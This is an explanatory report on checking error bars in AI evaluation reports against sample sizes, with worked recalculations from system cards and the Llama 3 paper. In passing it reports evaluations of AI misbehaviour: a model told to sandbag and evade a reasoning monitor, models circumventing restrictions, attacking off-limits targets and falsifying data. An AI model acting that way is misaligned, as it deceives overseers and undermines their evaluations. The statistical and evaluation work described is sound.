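# Recomputing error bars from sample sizes in frontier AI evaluation reports

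## What an error bar in an AI evaluation report claims

An error bar is a range around a measured value that shows how far chance could have moved it. AI developers print these ranges next to their models' test scores, usually as a number after a plus-or-minus sign. Many of these scores appear in system cards, the documents developers publish at a model's release to report its capability and safety evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, covers seven areas, including cybersecurity and coding ability.

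For some scores, a system card also gives the number of test questions and the number of attempts. The width of an error bar depends on those counts in a known way, so an outside reader can calculate how wide the bar should be and compare that with the printed one, without access to the model. The reader needs to be careful about what the bar measures, because two correct error bars for the same score can have very different widths.

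### Items, trials and runs

An item is one question, task or prompt in an evaluation. A trial is one attempt by the model at one item, and a run is one pass of the model over the whole set of items. Suppose an evaluation consists of 100 short programming tasks, each graded pass or fail by an automatic test. If the model attempts every task once and passes 80, that is one run of 100 trials, with a pass rate of 80%. Five such runs would make 500 trials of the same 100 items. Much of the difficulty with error bars comes from confusing the number of trials with the number of items.

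Developers use the words more loosely. Anthropic describes its standard capability scores as averages "over five trials", which here means five trials of every item, or five runs. The card is more explicit about Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model carries out on a computer's command line. It lists 10 trials per task for Mythos 5.1, or 660 in all.

### The standard error and the 95% interval

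How far could chance have moved the 80%? Write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so that the average is 0.8. A pass then lies 0.2 above the average and a fail lies 0.8 below it. The variance is the average squared distance:

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16.

For any pass rate p the same sum simplifies to p(1 − p). When results are independent, meaning that one result carries no information about the next, their variances add up. The number of passes in 100 trials therefore has a variance of 16 and a standard deviation of 4 passes, which is 4 percentage points of the score. This is the binomial standard error, and for n independent pass-or-fail results the general formula is

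standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Because of the square root, 400 items would halve the figure to 2 points, and a tenfold reduction would take 10,000.

A standard error is the standard deviation that the score would show if someone repeated the measurement many times. With a true pass rate of 80% and a standard error of 4 percentage points, about two in three repetitions would land between 76% and 84%. A 95% confidence interval uses this spread to put a range around the one score the developer has. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so the usual interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller (2024) recommends this formula for AI evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For a score of 80%, it gives 80 ± 7.84, or about 72% to 88%, where 7.84 is the interval's half-width.

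*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a 95% confidence interval as the output of a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The 95% therefore describes the procedure. The interval from 72% to 88% either contains the true value or misses it, and nobody can tell which from the interval alone. The score from a second measurement lands in the first interval only about 83% of the time, not 95%, because the second measurement is as noisy as the first.

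The number after a plus-or-minus sign can be a standard error or a 95% half-width, so "80% ± 4" and "80% ± 8" may describe the same result, the first with a standard error and the second with a 95% half-width. *ListQA* (2026), a paper about a benchmark of list-style factual questions, includes a checklist under which authors should state what kind of variability the bar captures, how they calculated it and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors may use bars of one standard error as long as they say so.

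System cards do not always meet that standard. In one card, Anthropic identifies the ±1.6–2 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as a standard error. Another table in that card gives Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests as 94.67% (± 0.73%), but neither the table nor its caption defines the ±.

### The same items again, or other items of the same kind

The standard error is defined in terms of repeating the measurement. The developer could repeat it either by giving the model the same 100 tasks again or by writing 100 new tasks of the same kind and using those.

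A fixed-item interval, which is for the first case, treats the items as given and covers only the randomness of the model's attempts. That randomness can be considerable, since language models normally generate text by drawing each next fragment at random from a set of probabilities. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across 60,000 recorded attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks. Even setting the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove the random draw, does not make its code fully repeatable.

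An item-sampling interval is for the second case. It covers both the randomness of the attempts and the chance that the evaluation could have contained different items of the same kind.

The fixed-item and item-sampling standard errors differ more when the model's chance of success varies more from task to task, which can't be seen from a single pass rate. If the model has an 80% chance on each of 100 tasks, another run could easily produce 76 or 84 passes, whether on the same tasks or new ones, so both standard errors are 4 points. If the model instead always solves 80 of the tasks and never solves the other 20, every run on these tasks gives exactly 80%, and the fixed-item standard error is zero. The item-sampling standard error is still 4 points, because a new set of tasks might contain 15 or 25 impossible ones. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures,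 with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) uses a similar case, with half the problems always solved and half never solved, to show that a band built for new problems can be wide around a score that has no noise.

In real evaluations, a model can get the same result almost every time it attempts a given problem. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, five times each under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The obvious calculation pools a model's 495 results under one prompt and treats them as independent. For the typical model, this produced an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the same problems. Zhou and colleagues tested one benchmark at one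 fairly low temperature setting, and they warn against applying these numbers elsewhere. However, the calculation will make the interval too narrow for new problems and too wide for the same problems whenever some problems are reliably easier for a model than others.

With one trial per item and independently chosen items, the 4-point binomial standard error measures how much the score would vary across new sets of items. For repeated runs on the same items, it is an upper limit, correct in the first imagined case and far too large in the second. A single run cannot show where a model lies between those extremes, because 80 passes look the same in both. Estimating a fixed-item interval requires at least two trials per item.

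*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the questions in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" for performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares intervals for both targets on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. The ordinary calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much too wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The choice of target can change a conclusion, because two models may differ significantly on the questions in the benchmark while the evidence is too weak to establish a difference on similar questions.

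Statisticians do not agree on which target should be the default. Miller treats the questions of an evaluation as a random draw from a large unseen population, because the purpose is to measure an underlying skill. Ye considers the fixed-item target right for reporting performance on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and the wider target right when the problems stand in for a population of tasks. The wider target is harder to justify in practice because hardly anyone draws benchmark items at random from a defined population. Zhou and colleagues, for example, took the most recent problems on a website, and they call the population reading of their own data an idealisation. Still, an interval that ignores the choice of tasks is of little use to a reader who wants to know how good a model is at programming, and not just at these 100 tasks.

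Both intervals leave out some sources of uncertainty. Rewording the prompt or using a different AI model as the grader can shift a score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that this variation does not shrink as the number of items grows. An error bar can therefore be calculated correctly and still understate how much the score would change if another laboratory ran the evaluation.

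### Recomputing a printed number

The idea of checking published statistics against each other predates AI evaluation reports. The best-known tool for this is statcheck, a free program for psychology papers. These papers typically report a test of whether an effect differs from zero as three numbers. The test statistic, such as t, expresses the size of the effect relative to its standard error. The degrees of freedom reflect how much data went into the test. The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least that extreme if there were no effect. Anyone who knows the type of test can calculate the p-value from the other two numbers.

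*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes how the program checks p-values. It converts an article to plain text, searches for test results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, and recalculates each p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom. If the recalculated p-value disagrees with the printed one, the program marks an inconsistency. If the disagreement also moves the result across the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, it marks a gross inconsistency. Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals, though they advise reading its flags with care. Half of the papers with test results in this format contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained a gross inconsistency.

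A check on reported statistics has to allow for rounding. In one of their examples, a paper reports t = 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and p < .05. A t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055, but a printed 2.0 can stand for anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which corresponds to p-values between .0498 and .0613. Because part of that range is below .05, statcheck accepts the result. Likewise, in any check of this kind, including one on AI scores, a printed number fails only if no unrounded values could have produced it.

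A pass from statcheck shows little more than that the reported numbers are consistent with each other. *Statistical heartburn*, a reanalysis of four articles from a food research laboratory at Cornell University, notes that statcheck found no errors in any of them. The program had failed to recognise most of the test statistics, and it cannot check whether a test statistic or its degrees of freedom are correct. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about internal consistency checks in general, including the GRIM test, which looks for averages that are impossible at the stated sample size, such as a score of 80.5% from one run over 100 pass-or-fail items. Checks like these do not establish that a number came from the experiment it is supposed to describe.

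The closest ancestor of the check on AI scores is a less famous test called DEBIT, short for "descriptive binary test", by James Heathers and Nick Brown. It applies to data with only two values, such as yes and no, coded as 1 and 0. Heathers recounts that it arose after an anonymous whistleblower sent the two of them some criminology papers. Its basis is the calculation from the programming example. In two-valued data the average p fixes the variance at p(1 − p), so anyone who knows the mean also knows the standard deviation. The usual sample version adds a small correction for the number of observations n:

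standard deviation = √(p(1 − p) × n/(n − 1)).

Readers can calculate the standard deviation of binary data from the mean and the sample size, so when a paper reports all three, they can check the numbers for mistakes. *sd-binary*, a help page for the statistical software package scrutiny, lists a function that does this calculation.

scrutiny's *DEBIT*, a guide to the same package, applies the test to seven sets of figures, all with a sample size of 1,683. Six pass. The seventh has a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.35, whereas the formula gives 0.39. Rounding cannot close the gap, since means from 0.185 to 0.195 give standard deviations between about 0.388 and 0.396. The package then tries neighbouring values, to see whether a small slip could explain the failure. A mean of 0.14 or 0.15 would fit the printed standard deviation, but no sample size within five of the original would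 help.

Heathers calls DEBIT useful where it applies but rarely applicable, because few papers print the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable. The idea suits AI evaluations better, because so many of their items end in a pass or a fail. Evaluation reports, however, print a standard error (the standard deviation divided by √n) or a half-width instead of a standard deviation. An error bar therefore depends heavily on the sample size, so the check on AI scores tests the count as well as the score. The sample size hardly matters in DEBIT once it is large, which is why changing it did not make the failed example pass.

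Miller recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error with every score, and illustrates the format with invented results. In one row, a model scores 65.5% on 5,000 questions with a standard error of 0.7%. The binomial formula gives 0.67%, which rounds to the printed figure. In another, the same model scores 83.6% on 164 questions with a standard error of 3.2%, but the formula gives 2.9% (own arithmetic, assuming independent pass-or-fail results), a difference too large to be due to rounding. The discrepancy affects no real result, but a reader can find it in under a minute from one row of the table.

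If the results are independent, any two of the pass rate, the number of results and the standard error determine the third, with one ambiguity. A score of 80% with a standard error of 4 points implies 100 results. A count of 100 with the same standard error implies a score of either 80% or 20%, because the formula gives both scores the same standard error.

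## What reports disclose, and whether the check can be run

A reader may need nine pieces of information to check the error bar on a published score, because they have to know what each number refers to.

| Information | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| Score | A reader can calculate only the largest possible standard error, 0.5/√n, which belongs to a score of 50%. |
| Half-width | A reader can calculate an error bar but has no printed one to compare it with. |
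| Meaning of the half-width (one standard error or a 95% interval) | A bar that is wrong by a factor of about two can go unnoticed. |
| Scoring rule (pass or fail, or partial credit) | The binomial formula may give only an upper limit. |
| Number of items | The bar gives an implied sample size, but the reader cannot tell whether that size is right. |
| Trials per item | A narrow bar could come from many attempts or from a mistake. |
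| Grouping of items | A bar that matches the formula may still be too narrow, because related items carry less information than independent ones. |
| Exclusions | The reader does not know how many results the score rests on. |
| Method of calculation | The bar may cover only the randomness of the model's attempts, or the choice of items as well. |

### Counts and labels in one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, describes dozens of evaluations, some in much more detail than others. One of the fullest descriptions covers a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. OpenAI told the model to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and a second model, the monitor, looked for signs of this in the first model's written reasoning. The chart's caption lists 400 questions, three samples per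 question and 95% Wilson confidence intervals. A Wilson interval is a range for a proportion that never goes below 0% or above 100%, so it usually extends further on one side of the measured proportion than on the other.

The sample size of 1,200 is the wrong one for the main result, which is the monitor's recall, the share of sandbagged questions on which it detected the sandbagging. A question counts as sandbagged only if the model normally answers it correctly and gets it wrong under the instruction, and OpenAI does not say how many such questions there were. The instruction lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%, so at least about 190 of the 1,200 answers must have changed from right to wrong. Recall was below 11% when OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitor. At 11%, the ordinary formula gives a 95% half-width of 1.8 points for 1,200 results and 4.4 points for 190 (own arithmetic, pairing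 each answer with one from the normal condition and treating answers as independent). A reader who relied on the caption could therefore conclude that a correct error bar was more than twice as wide as it should be.

Another test measures how often models refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI labels the error bars as 95% confidence intervals but doesn't give the number of prompts. It describes them only as a fixed set, half of them written by an attacker model that had no part in generating training data. A reader can calculate the sample size each interval implies but has no reported count to compare it with.

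For some evaluations, the text gives neither an error bar nor a sample size. In simulated workplaces, for example, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol circumvented restrictions in 0.2% of cases when it had a policy on asking the user for confirmation. That rate implies at least 400 cases, since one violation in fewer cases would be more than 0.25% and would not round to 0.2% (own arithmetic, assuming each case counts equally).

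Other results come with good counts but no error bar to check. To estimate how Astra would behave as a coding assistant inside the company, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks and had the model write one new final turn for each. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour, or 0.063%, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts give a standard error of 0.011 percentage points for Astra (own arithmetic, assuming independent tasks). That assumption is doubtful, since many tasks may come from the same employee or project, and the description does not give the number of either.

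### Inferring the number of runs from a score

For its biology tests, OpenAI states the number of questions but not the number of runs. The score can hint at how many there were, because one run over n pass-or-fail questions can only produce a multiple of 1/n. The GRIM test uses the same principle.

Astra scored 55.78% on 322 questions about virology experiments, and 63.11% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The first score cannot come from a single run, because 179 correct answers out of 322 make 55.59% and 180 make 55.90%. The smallest number of runs that fits both scores is five, which would give 898 and 1,016 correct answers out of 1,610. For 108 questions about published laboratory protocols, the smallest number is three, and for the 156 questions in TroubleshootingBench it is seven (own arithmetic, assuming pass-or-fail grading and equal numbers of attempts at every question).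 The score of 78.05% on 41 software bugs from OpenAI's own research matches one run with 32 successes.

These inferences are weak. With 1,610 results, about one in six scores with two decimals would match a whole number of correct answers by chance. Partial credit or a few dropped questions would also invalidate the calculation, and for TroubleshootingBench that may be a better explanation than seven runs. The number of runs still matters because it affects the standard error. For the virology score, the binomial standard error is 2.8 points with 322 results, but it would be 1.2 if five runs were treated as 1,610 independent results.

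### Refusals, related items and partial credit

Exclusions can change both the score and the sample size. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% with refusals counted as successes. These scores correspond to 38 and 54 questions, so Astra refused 16. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refusals out of its scores. Under that rule the result would be 38 out of 44, or 86.4%. The standard error is 6.2 points if refusals count as failures, 3.9 if they count as successes and 5.2 if they are left out (own arithmetic, assuming one independent answer per question). Astra falls below the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold for this test only if refusals count as failures. The card gives SecureBio's own results, such as 57.8% on a virology test, without the number of refusals, so readers can't work out the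 sample size even if they know the length of the test.

Grouping is easier to find in the card, though it appears in the descriptions of the tests. The 156 questions in TroubleshootingBench come from 52 laboratory protocols, with three questions for each. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, has 262 program files built from only 19 programs. In a test of assistants based on Astra, OpenAI sent each assistant 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks, and repeated this 100 times. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. An interval based on 16,600 results would be far narrower than one based on 100 sessions, but the emails within a session all went to the same assistant, so their results may not be independent.

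The binomial formula also assumes that every result is a pass or a fail. ExploitBench, a set of 41 known security flaws in a browser component, awards partial credit. OpenAI lists 16 capabilities for each flaw, counts how many the model demonstrated across five attempts, and gives full marks for complete control of the program. Scores with partial credit vary less than pass-or-fail scores with the same average. GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model than Astra, scored 81.7%, for which the formula gives a standard error of 6.0 points (own arithmetic, treating the flaws as independent). A printed standard error could be smaller than this and still be correct, but one well above it would be suspicious.

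Readers cannot calculate even an upper limit of this kind for some scores. OpenAI adjusts scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench for answer length. In a test of hidden malicious instructions, the company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over types of harmful behaviour. The 1,810 is therefore not the sample size in the formula.

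Readers also need to note which version of a card they use. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores on September 22, nearly three weeks after publication, because it had misconfigured the original evaluations. A reader who combined a score from one version with a count or error bar from the other could find a mismatch that neither version contains.

### What outside testers report

The outside organisations in the Astra card mostly report raw counts, which are more useful than rounded percentages. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On another of Irregular's tests, Astra solved 9 of 10 challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. The 9 out of 10 is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because any model that sometimes succeeds will solve more challenges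 with more tries.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put Astra in simulated security exercises and counted how often it attacked off-limits targets on the internet. It did so in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI gives exact counts but does not say how many different scenarios they cover. Running 500 scenarios once each would give a better estimate of Astra's general behaviour than running ten scenarios 50 times each.

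The extreme case of unequal sample sizes comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra had a hundred times as many runs, so a single count for the whole evaluation would not have been enough to recompute the error bars. The 10,000 runs also appear to repeat one task, so they support only a fixed-item interval.

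The table compares these examples with Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. All the figures come from cards published in September 2026.

| Source | Evaluation | Error bar in the text or caption | Items | Trials per item | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 | ±1.6–2 points, standard error | 66 | 10 | Compare the printed bar with a recomputed one |
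| OpenAI | Monitor's recall on sandbagged questions | 95% Wilson interval | 400, not all sandbagged | 3 | Set rough limits on the width |
| OpenAI | Refusal of jailbreaks | 95% interval | No count | No count | Calculate an implied sample size |
| OpenAI | Virology questions | None | 322 | No count | Calculate a bar for an assumed number of runs |
| OpenAI | Replayed coding tasks | None | 54,218 | 1 | Calculate a bar |
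| Irregular, in OpenAI's card | Exploiting software flaws | None | 226 | No count | Calculate a bar for an assumed number of attempts |
| UK AISI, in OpenAI's card | Attacks on off-limits targets | None | No count | 499 and 500 samples in all | Calculate a bar that ignores any repeated scenarios |
| Apollo Research, in OpenAI's card | Falsified data | None | Apparently 1 | 10,000 for Astra | Calculate a fixed-item interval |

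Only the Terminal-Bench result combines a numerical error bar, a label and both counts. Both companies have since issued newer system cards. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, and Mowshowitz (2026) discussed Anthropic's in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on November 11.

### How developers label their bars

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo (2026), a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, looks at how developers and evaluation organisations label the error bars in their charts. Arawjo concludes that almost all the bars show plus or minus one standard error, and that most have no clear label. Google DeepMind reports the accuracy of a system for mathematics with standard errors. Scale AI, a company that runs public leaderboards, prints a number after a plus-or-minus sign and calls it only a "range". Epoch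 AI, a research group, labels the bars in its interactive chart as standard errors in only two of the chart's views. Arawjo found 95% intervals in only one report, by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and the bars in that report were so faint that they were hard to see.

Anthropic labels some recent results as using bootstrap sampling within problems. Arawjo objects that this describes a procedure, but readers can't tell from it whether the error bar is a standard error or a confidence interval, or at what confidence level. The label is still somewhat useful, because sampling within problems presumably means keeping every problem and redrawing the model's attempts at it, which would make the bar a fixed-item error bar.

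This survey is informal. Arawjo collected the examples largely from a month of social media posts and did not count how many bars were of each type, so "almost all" is not a measured share. OpenAI's Astra card, which labels its 95% intervals, is a second exception, after METR's report. The evidence does justify caution about unlabelled bars, so a reader should test such a bar against both meanings and call it a mismatch only if it fits neither.

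Arawjo worries mainly that people misread standard errors in charts. A bar of one standard error on each side captures the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does, and they see a real difference wherever two bars do not overlap. Arawjo would therefore plot 95% intervals by default, always label them, and also report the standard error, as Miller recommends. Either kind of bar can be used for the check if it is clearly labeled.

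Many evaluations have no error bars. Arawjo cites a finding that 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks ran a statistical test. This does not show how often the check is possible, because the figure covers research papers rather than system cards, and a paper can print error bars without running a test. It does suggest that even people who design benchmarks rarely quantify uncertainty.

### What evaluation software records

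Developers could supply most of the missing information with little effort, because common evaluation programs already record results item by item. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software package that reads these records from two such programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, and converts them into a table with one row per attempt. Each row gives the item, model and score, and optionally the benchmark or category and the attempt number. Anyone with this table can count the items and trials, see whether the scores are passes and fails, and calculate the error bar in several ways instead of guessing how the developer did it.

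The package offers Wilson and exact binomial intervals for pass-or-fail results, and uses the bootstrap for other scores. It can also resample whole groups of related results instead of single results. Chandrahas warns that the Wilson and exact intervals assume independent results, and repeated answers to the same question are not independent. The warning would apply to OpenAI's sandbagging chart if the company pooled the three samples for each question, but the caption does not say whether it did.

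The package can also write a one-line summary for publication, which omits much of the information in the table. A sample line gives a difference of 0.034 between two models, a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.063, a p-value and 1,319 items, but neither model's score. Even with both scores, a reader could not recompute the interval, because both models answered the same items and the width depends on how often only one of them was right. The printed interval implies that this happened on about 29% of the items (own arithmetic, assuming one pass-or-fail result per item and the normal formula). If the better model had solved every item the other solved, the figure would be 3.4% and the interval much narrower. Readers could check the interval if the line also gave the share of items on which only one model was right.

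If a report omits the number of questions in a public benchmark, a reader can sometimes find it elsewhere. Chandrahas reanalysed a table from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models, which compares nine models on the knowledge test MMLU. The results for individual questions are not public, but the test is, and Chandrahas puts its length at 14,042 questions. Chandrahas multiplied each score by that number to get the number of correct answers, then calculated 95% intervals for all nine models and tested the differences between them. After a correction for the 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. These were the smallest, at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points.

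The reconstruction treats the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. Chandrahas argues that this makes three an upper limit, because models tend to get the same questions wrong and comparing them question by question would detect smaller differences. The method also takes the published scores as given. Meta's table does not show whether all nine came from the same test procedure or whether some were other companies' own figures, and a reader cannot work this out from the scores and the number of questions. For private tests such as OpenAI's jailbreak prompts, a reader cannot look up how many prompts the test contains.

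## Recomputing a bar from a score and a count

A reader can check an error bar in two directions. The forward calculation uses the score and the sample size to find how wide the bar should be, and the reader compares that width with the printed one. The backward calculation uses the score and the printed bar to find the implied sample size, which is the number of independent results that would produce a bar of that width. The backward calculation doesn't need a disclosed count, and if a forward check has failed, the implied sample size can suggest what went wrong.

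### From the count to the bar

The forward formula multiplies the binomial standard error by a factor z:

h = z × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here p is the score as a fraction, n is the number of independent pass-or-fail results, and h is the half-width. The value of z is 1.96 for a 95% interval and 1 for a bar of one standard error.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models, is a good place to practise, because Meta gives this formula, with z = 1.96, as the source of its error bars. One of the tests is HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The smallest of the three Llama 3 models scored 37.2% before its final training, with a printed half-width of 7.4 points. The calculation takes four steps (own arithmetic, assuming one independent result per problem):

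1. Multiply the pass rate by the failure rate: 0.372 × 0.628 = 0.2336.
2. Divide by the number of problems: 0.2336/164 = 0.001424.
3. Take the square root, which is the standard error: 0.0377, or 3.77 points.
4. Multiply by 1.96: 7.40 points.

The result agrees with the printed bar. The match isn't always this clear, because the score and the half-width are both rounded. In the same report, GPT-4o has a HumanEval score of 90.2% with a half-width of 4.5 points. For a score of exactly 90.2%, the formula gives 4.5504, which rounds to 4.6. But the unrounded score could be anywhere from 90.15% to 90.25%, which gives half-widths from 4.56 down to 4.54. The lower end rounds to 4.5, so the printed bar is consistent with the formula. One run with 148 correct solutions would have produced it, since 148/164 is 90.24% (own arithmetic).

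A reader should therefore calculate the half-width at both ends of the score's rounding range, and count the bar as a mismatch only if no value between those two half-widths rounds to the printed one. If the score's range includes 50%, the reader also needs the half-width at 50%, where it is largest. By this rule, all 20 HumanEval bars in Meta's two tables of coding results are consistent with 164 problems.

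Even so, Meta calls its intervals a lower bound on the real variation, because the choice of test questions is only one source of it.

### From the bar to the count

Solving the same formula for n gives the implied sample size:

n = z² × p(1 − p)/h².

For the first HumanEval bar, n is 3.84 × 0.2336/0.074², or about 164. Because the printed score and half-width are rounded, they give a range for n. The largest n comes from the smallest half-width and the score closest to 50% that round to the printed values. The smallest n comes from the largest half-width and the score furthest from 50% that do so. A printed 37.2 ± 7.4 is compatible with 162 to 166 results (own arithmetic).

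Rounding the half-width usually affects the implied sample size far more than rounding the score does. The formula squares the half-width h, so a 1% error in h becomes an error of about 2% in the sample size. A half-width reported as 7.4 is precise enough to distinguish 164 problems from 170, but one reported as 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, which makes the largest implied sample size almost three times the smallest.

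Several error bars for the same test can narrow the range of possible problem counts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Meta reports 57.2 ± 2.7 for one model and 88.4 ± 1.7 for another. The first bar implies 1,240 to 1,340 problems and the second 1,280 to 1,450. If both models answered the same problems, there were between 1,280 and 1,340 of them (own arithmetic).

The backward calculation can also show that a score comes from a different set of items than the benchmark's name suggests. Meta used GSM8K a second time, to test how well models handle long inputs, and reported a score of 60.0 ± 9.6. The implied sample size is 99 to 101 (own arithmetic), so Meta apparently used about 100 of the problems. A reader who ran the forward calculation with the full size of GSM8K would expect a half-width of about 2.6 points and wrongly conclude that the printed one was too wide.

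The most precise results come from very short tests. Meta also gave the models exams written for people, including Advanced Placement (AP) exams for American high school students, but left out every question with an image, so we can't take the count from an exam's official length. On AP Physics, the smallest model scored 57.1 ± 25.9, which implies between 13.97 and 14.09 questions. The only whole number in that range is 14, and 8 correct answers out of 14 is 57.1% (own arithmetic).

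### Which kind of bar it is

The caption of Meta's exam table does not define the number after the plus-or-minus sign, but the physics score shows that the bar must be a 95% interval. If the 25.9 reported for physics were a standard error, the implied number of questions would be between 3.64 and 3.67, a range that contains no whole number.

With longer tests, it is harder to tell whether a bar shows a standard error or a 95% interval. The half-width of a 95% interval is 1.96 times the standard error, so a wrong guess changes the implied sample size by a factor of 1.96², or 3.84. A score of 80% ± 4 implies 100 results if the 4 is a standard error and 384 if it is a 95% half-width.

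This factor is close enough to 4 to cause confusion. If a developer runs 100 items once and prints a standard error of 4 points without a label, a reader who takes it for a 95% half-width will calculate a sample size of 384 and may conclude that the developer ran every item four times. Four runs treated as 400 independent results would give a 95% half-width of 3.92 points, which also rounds to 4 (own arithmetic). A reader would need to know the half-width to within about 2% to tell the two explanations apart from the bar alone. Without a label, it is safer to calculate both sample sizes and look for other evidence, such as a second test in the same report whose length is public.

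### Scores with partial credit

For partial-credit scores such as those on ExploitBench, the binomial formula gives only an upper limit, because the variance of the scores can't exceed p(1 − p), where p is their average. The variance is the average of the squared scores minus p². Squaring a score between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the average of the squared scores is at most p, and the variance is at most p − p², which equals p(1 − p). The variance reaches this limit only when every score is 0 or 1, because only those scores equal their own squares.

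For example, a model might average 80% on 100 items by scoring 1 on half of them and 0.6 on the other half. The variance is then 0.04 instead of 0.16, and the standard error is 2 percentage points instead of 4.

In a test described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model tried to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, with five attempts in each of 50 categories. Each attempt scored 0 for no progress, 0.5 for an intermediate step or 1 for a working exploit. Sonnet 5 scored 0.5 in 33 of the 250 attempts and 0 in the rest, for an average of 6.6%. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.57 points for that average, but the actual scores give 1.07. A reader who used the binomial formula to work backward from the correct bar would infer 538 attempts, more than twice the real number (own arithmetic, treating the attempts as independent).

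The implied sample size for a partial-credit score can therefore be larger than the real one, but not much smaller. The usual sample correction raises the limit on the standard error only slightly, for example from 4.00 to 4.02 points with 100 items.

The Llama 3 report has the opposite problem. Miller points out that Meta applied the binomial formula to all its scores, including fractional ones such as F1, which gives partial credit for words an answer shares with the reference answer. The formula tends to make the bars for fractional scores too wide. Meta cites preliminary bootstrap experiments to support the formula, but only for discrete metrics, which don't include F1.

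These bars would still pass the check, because a reader who uses the binomial formula repeats Meta's calculation. The correct bars would be narrower, so they would appear to come from more questions than the tests contain. The check can show which formula a developer used, but a reader needs to know the scoring rule to judge whether it was the right one. Meta's bars are too wide only with respect to the scoring. Miller expects the bars for reading comprehension to be too narrow overall, because those tests ask several related questions about each passage.

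### An illustration with invented numbers

Miller's table gives invented results for two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks. As described above, Galleon's standard error passes the check on MATH and fails it on HumanEval. The other four standard errors include a borderline case and a second clear failure (this report's calculation, assuming independent pass-or-fail results).

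| Benchmark and model | Questions | Score | Standard error in Miller's table | Recomputed | Implied number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Galleon | 5,000 | 65.5% | 0.7 | 0.67 | 4,010–5,350 |
| MATH, Dreadnought | 5,000 | 63.0% | 0.7 | 0.68 | 4,140–5,520 |
| HumanEval, Galleon | 164 | 83.6% | 3.2 | 2.89 | 130–138 |
| HumanEval, Dreadnought | 164 | 86.7% | 3.0 | 2.65 | 124–132 |
| MGSM, Galleon | 2,500 | 75.3% | 0.9 | 0.86 | 2,060–2,580 |
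| MGSM, Dreadnought | 2,500 | 78.0% | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1,900–2,380 |

Both results pass on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, Galleon's result passes but Dreadnought's narrowly fails, since 0.83 rounds to 0.8.

The HumanEval failures are larger, and rounding can't explain them. Partial credit can't either, because it would make the bars narrower than the formula predicts, and these are wider. Working backward shows that a test of 130 to 132 questions would produce both standard errors, so the two are at least consistent with each other. The scores also don't fit a single run of 164 questions. In such a run, 137 correct answers make 83.5% and 138 make 84.1%, so 83.6% is impossible, as is 86.7% for the same reason.

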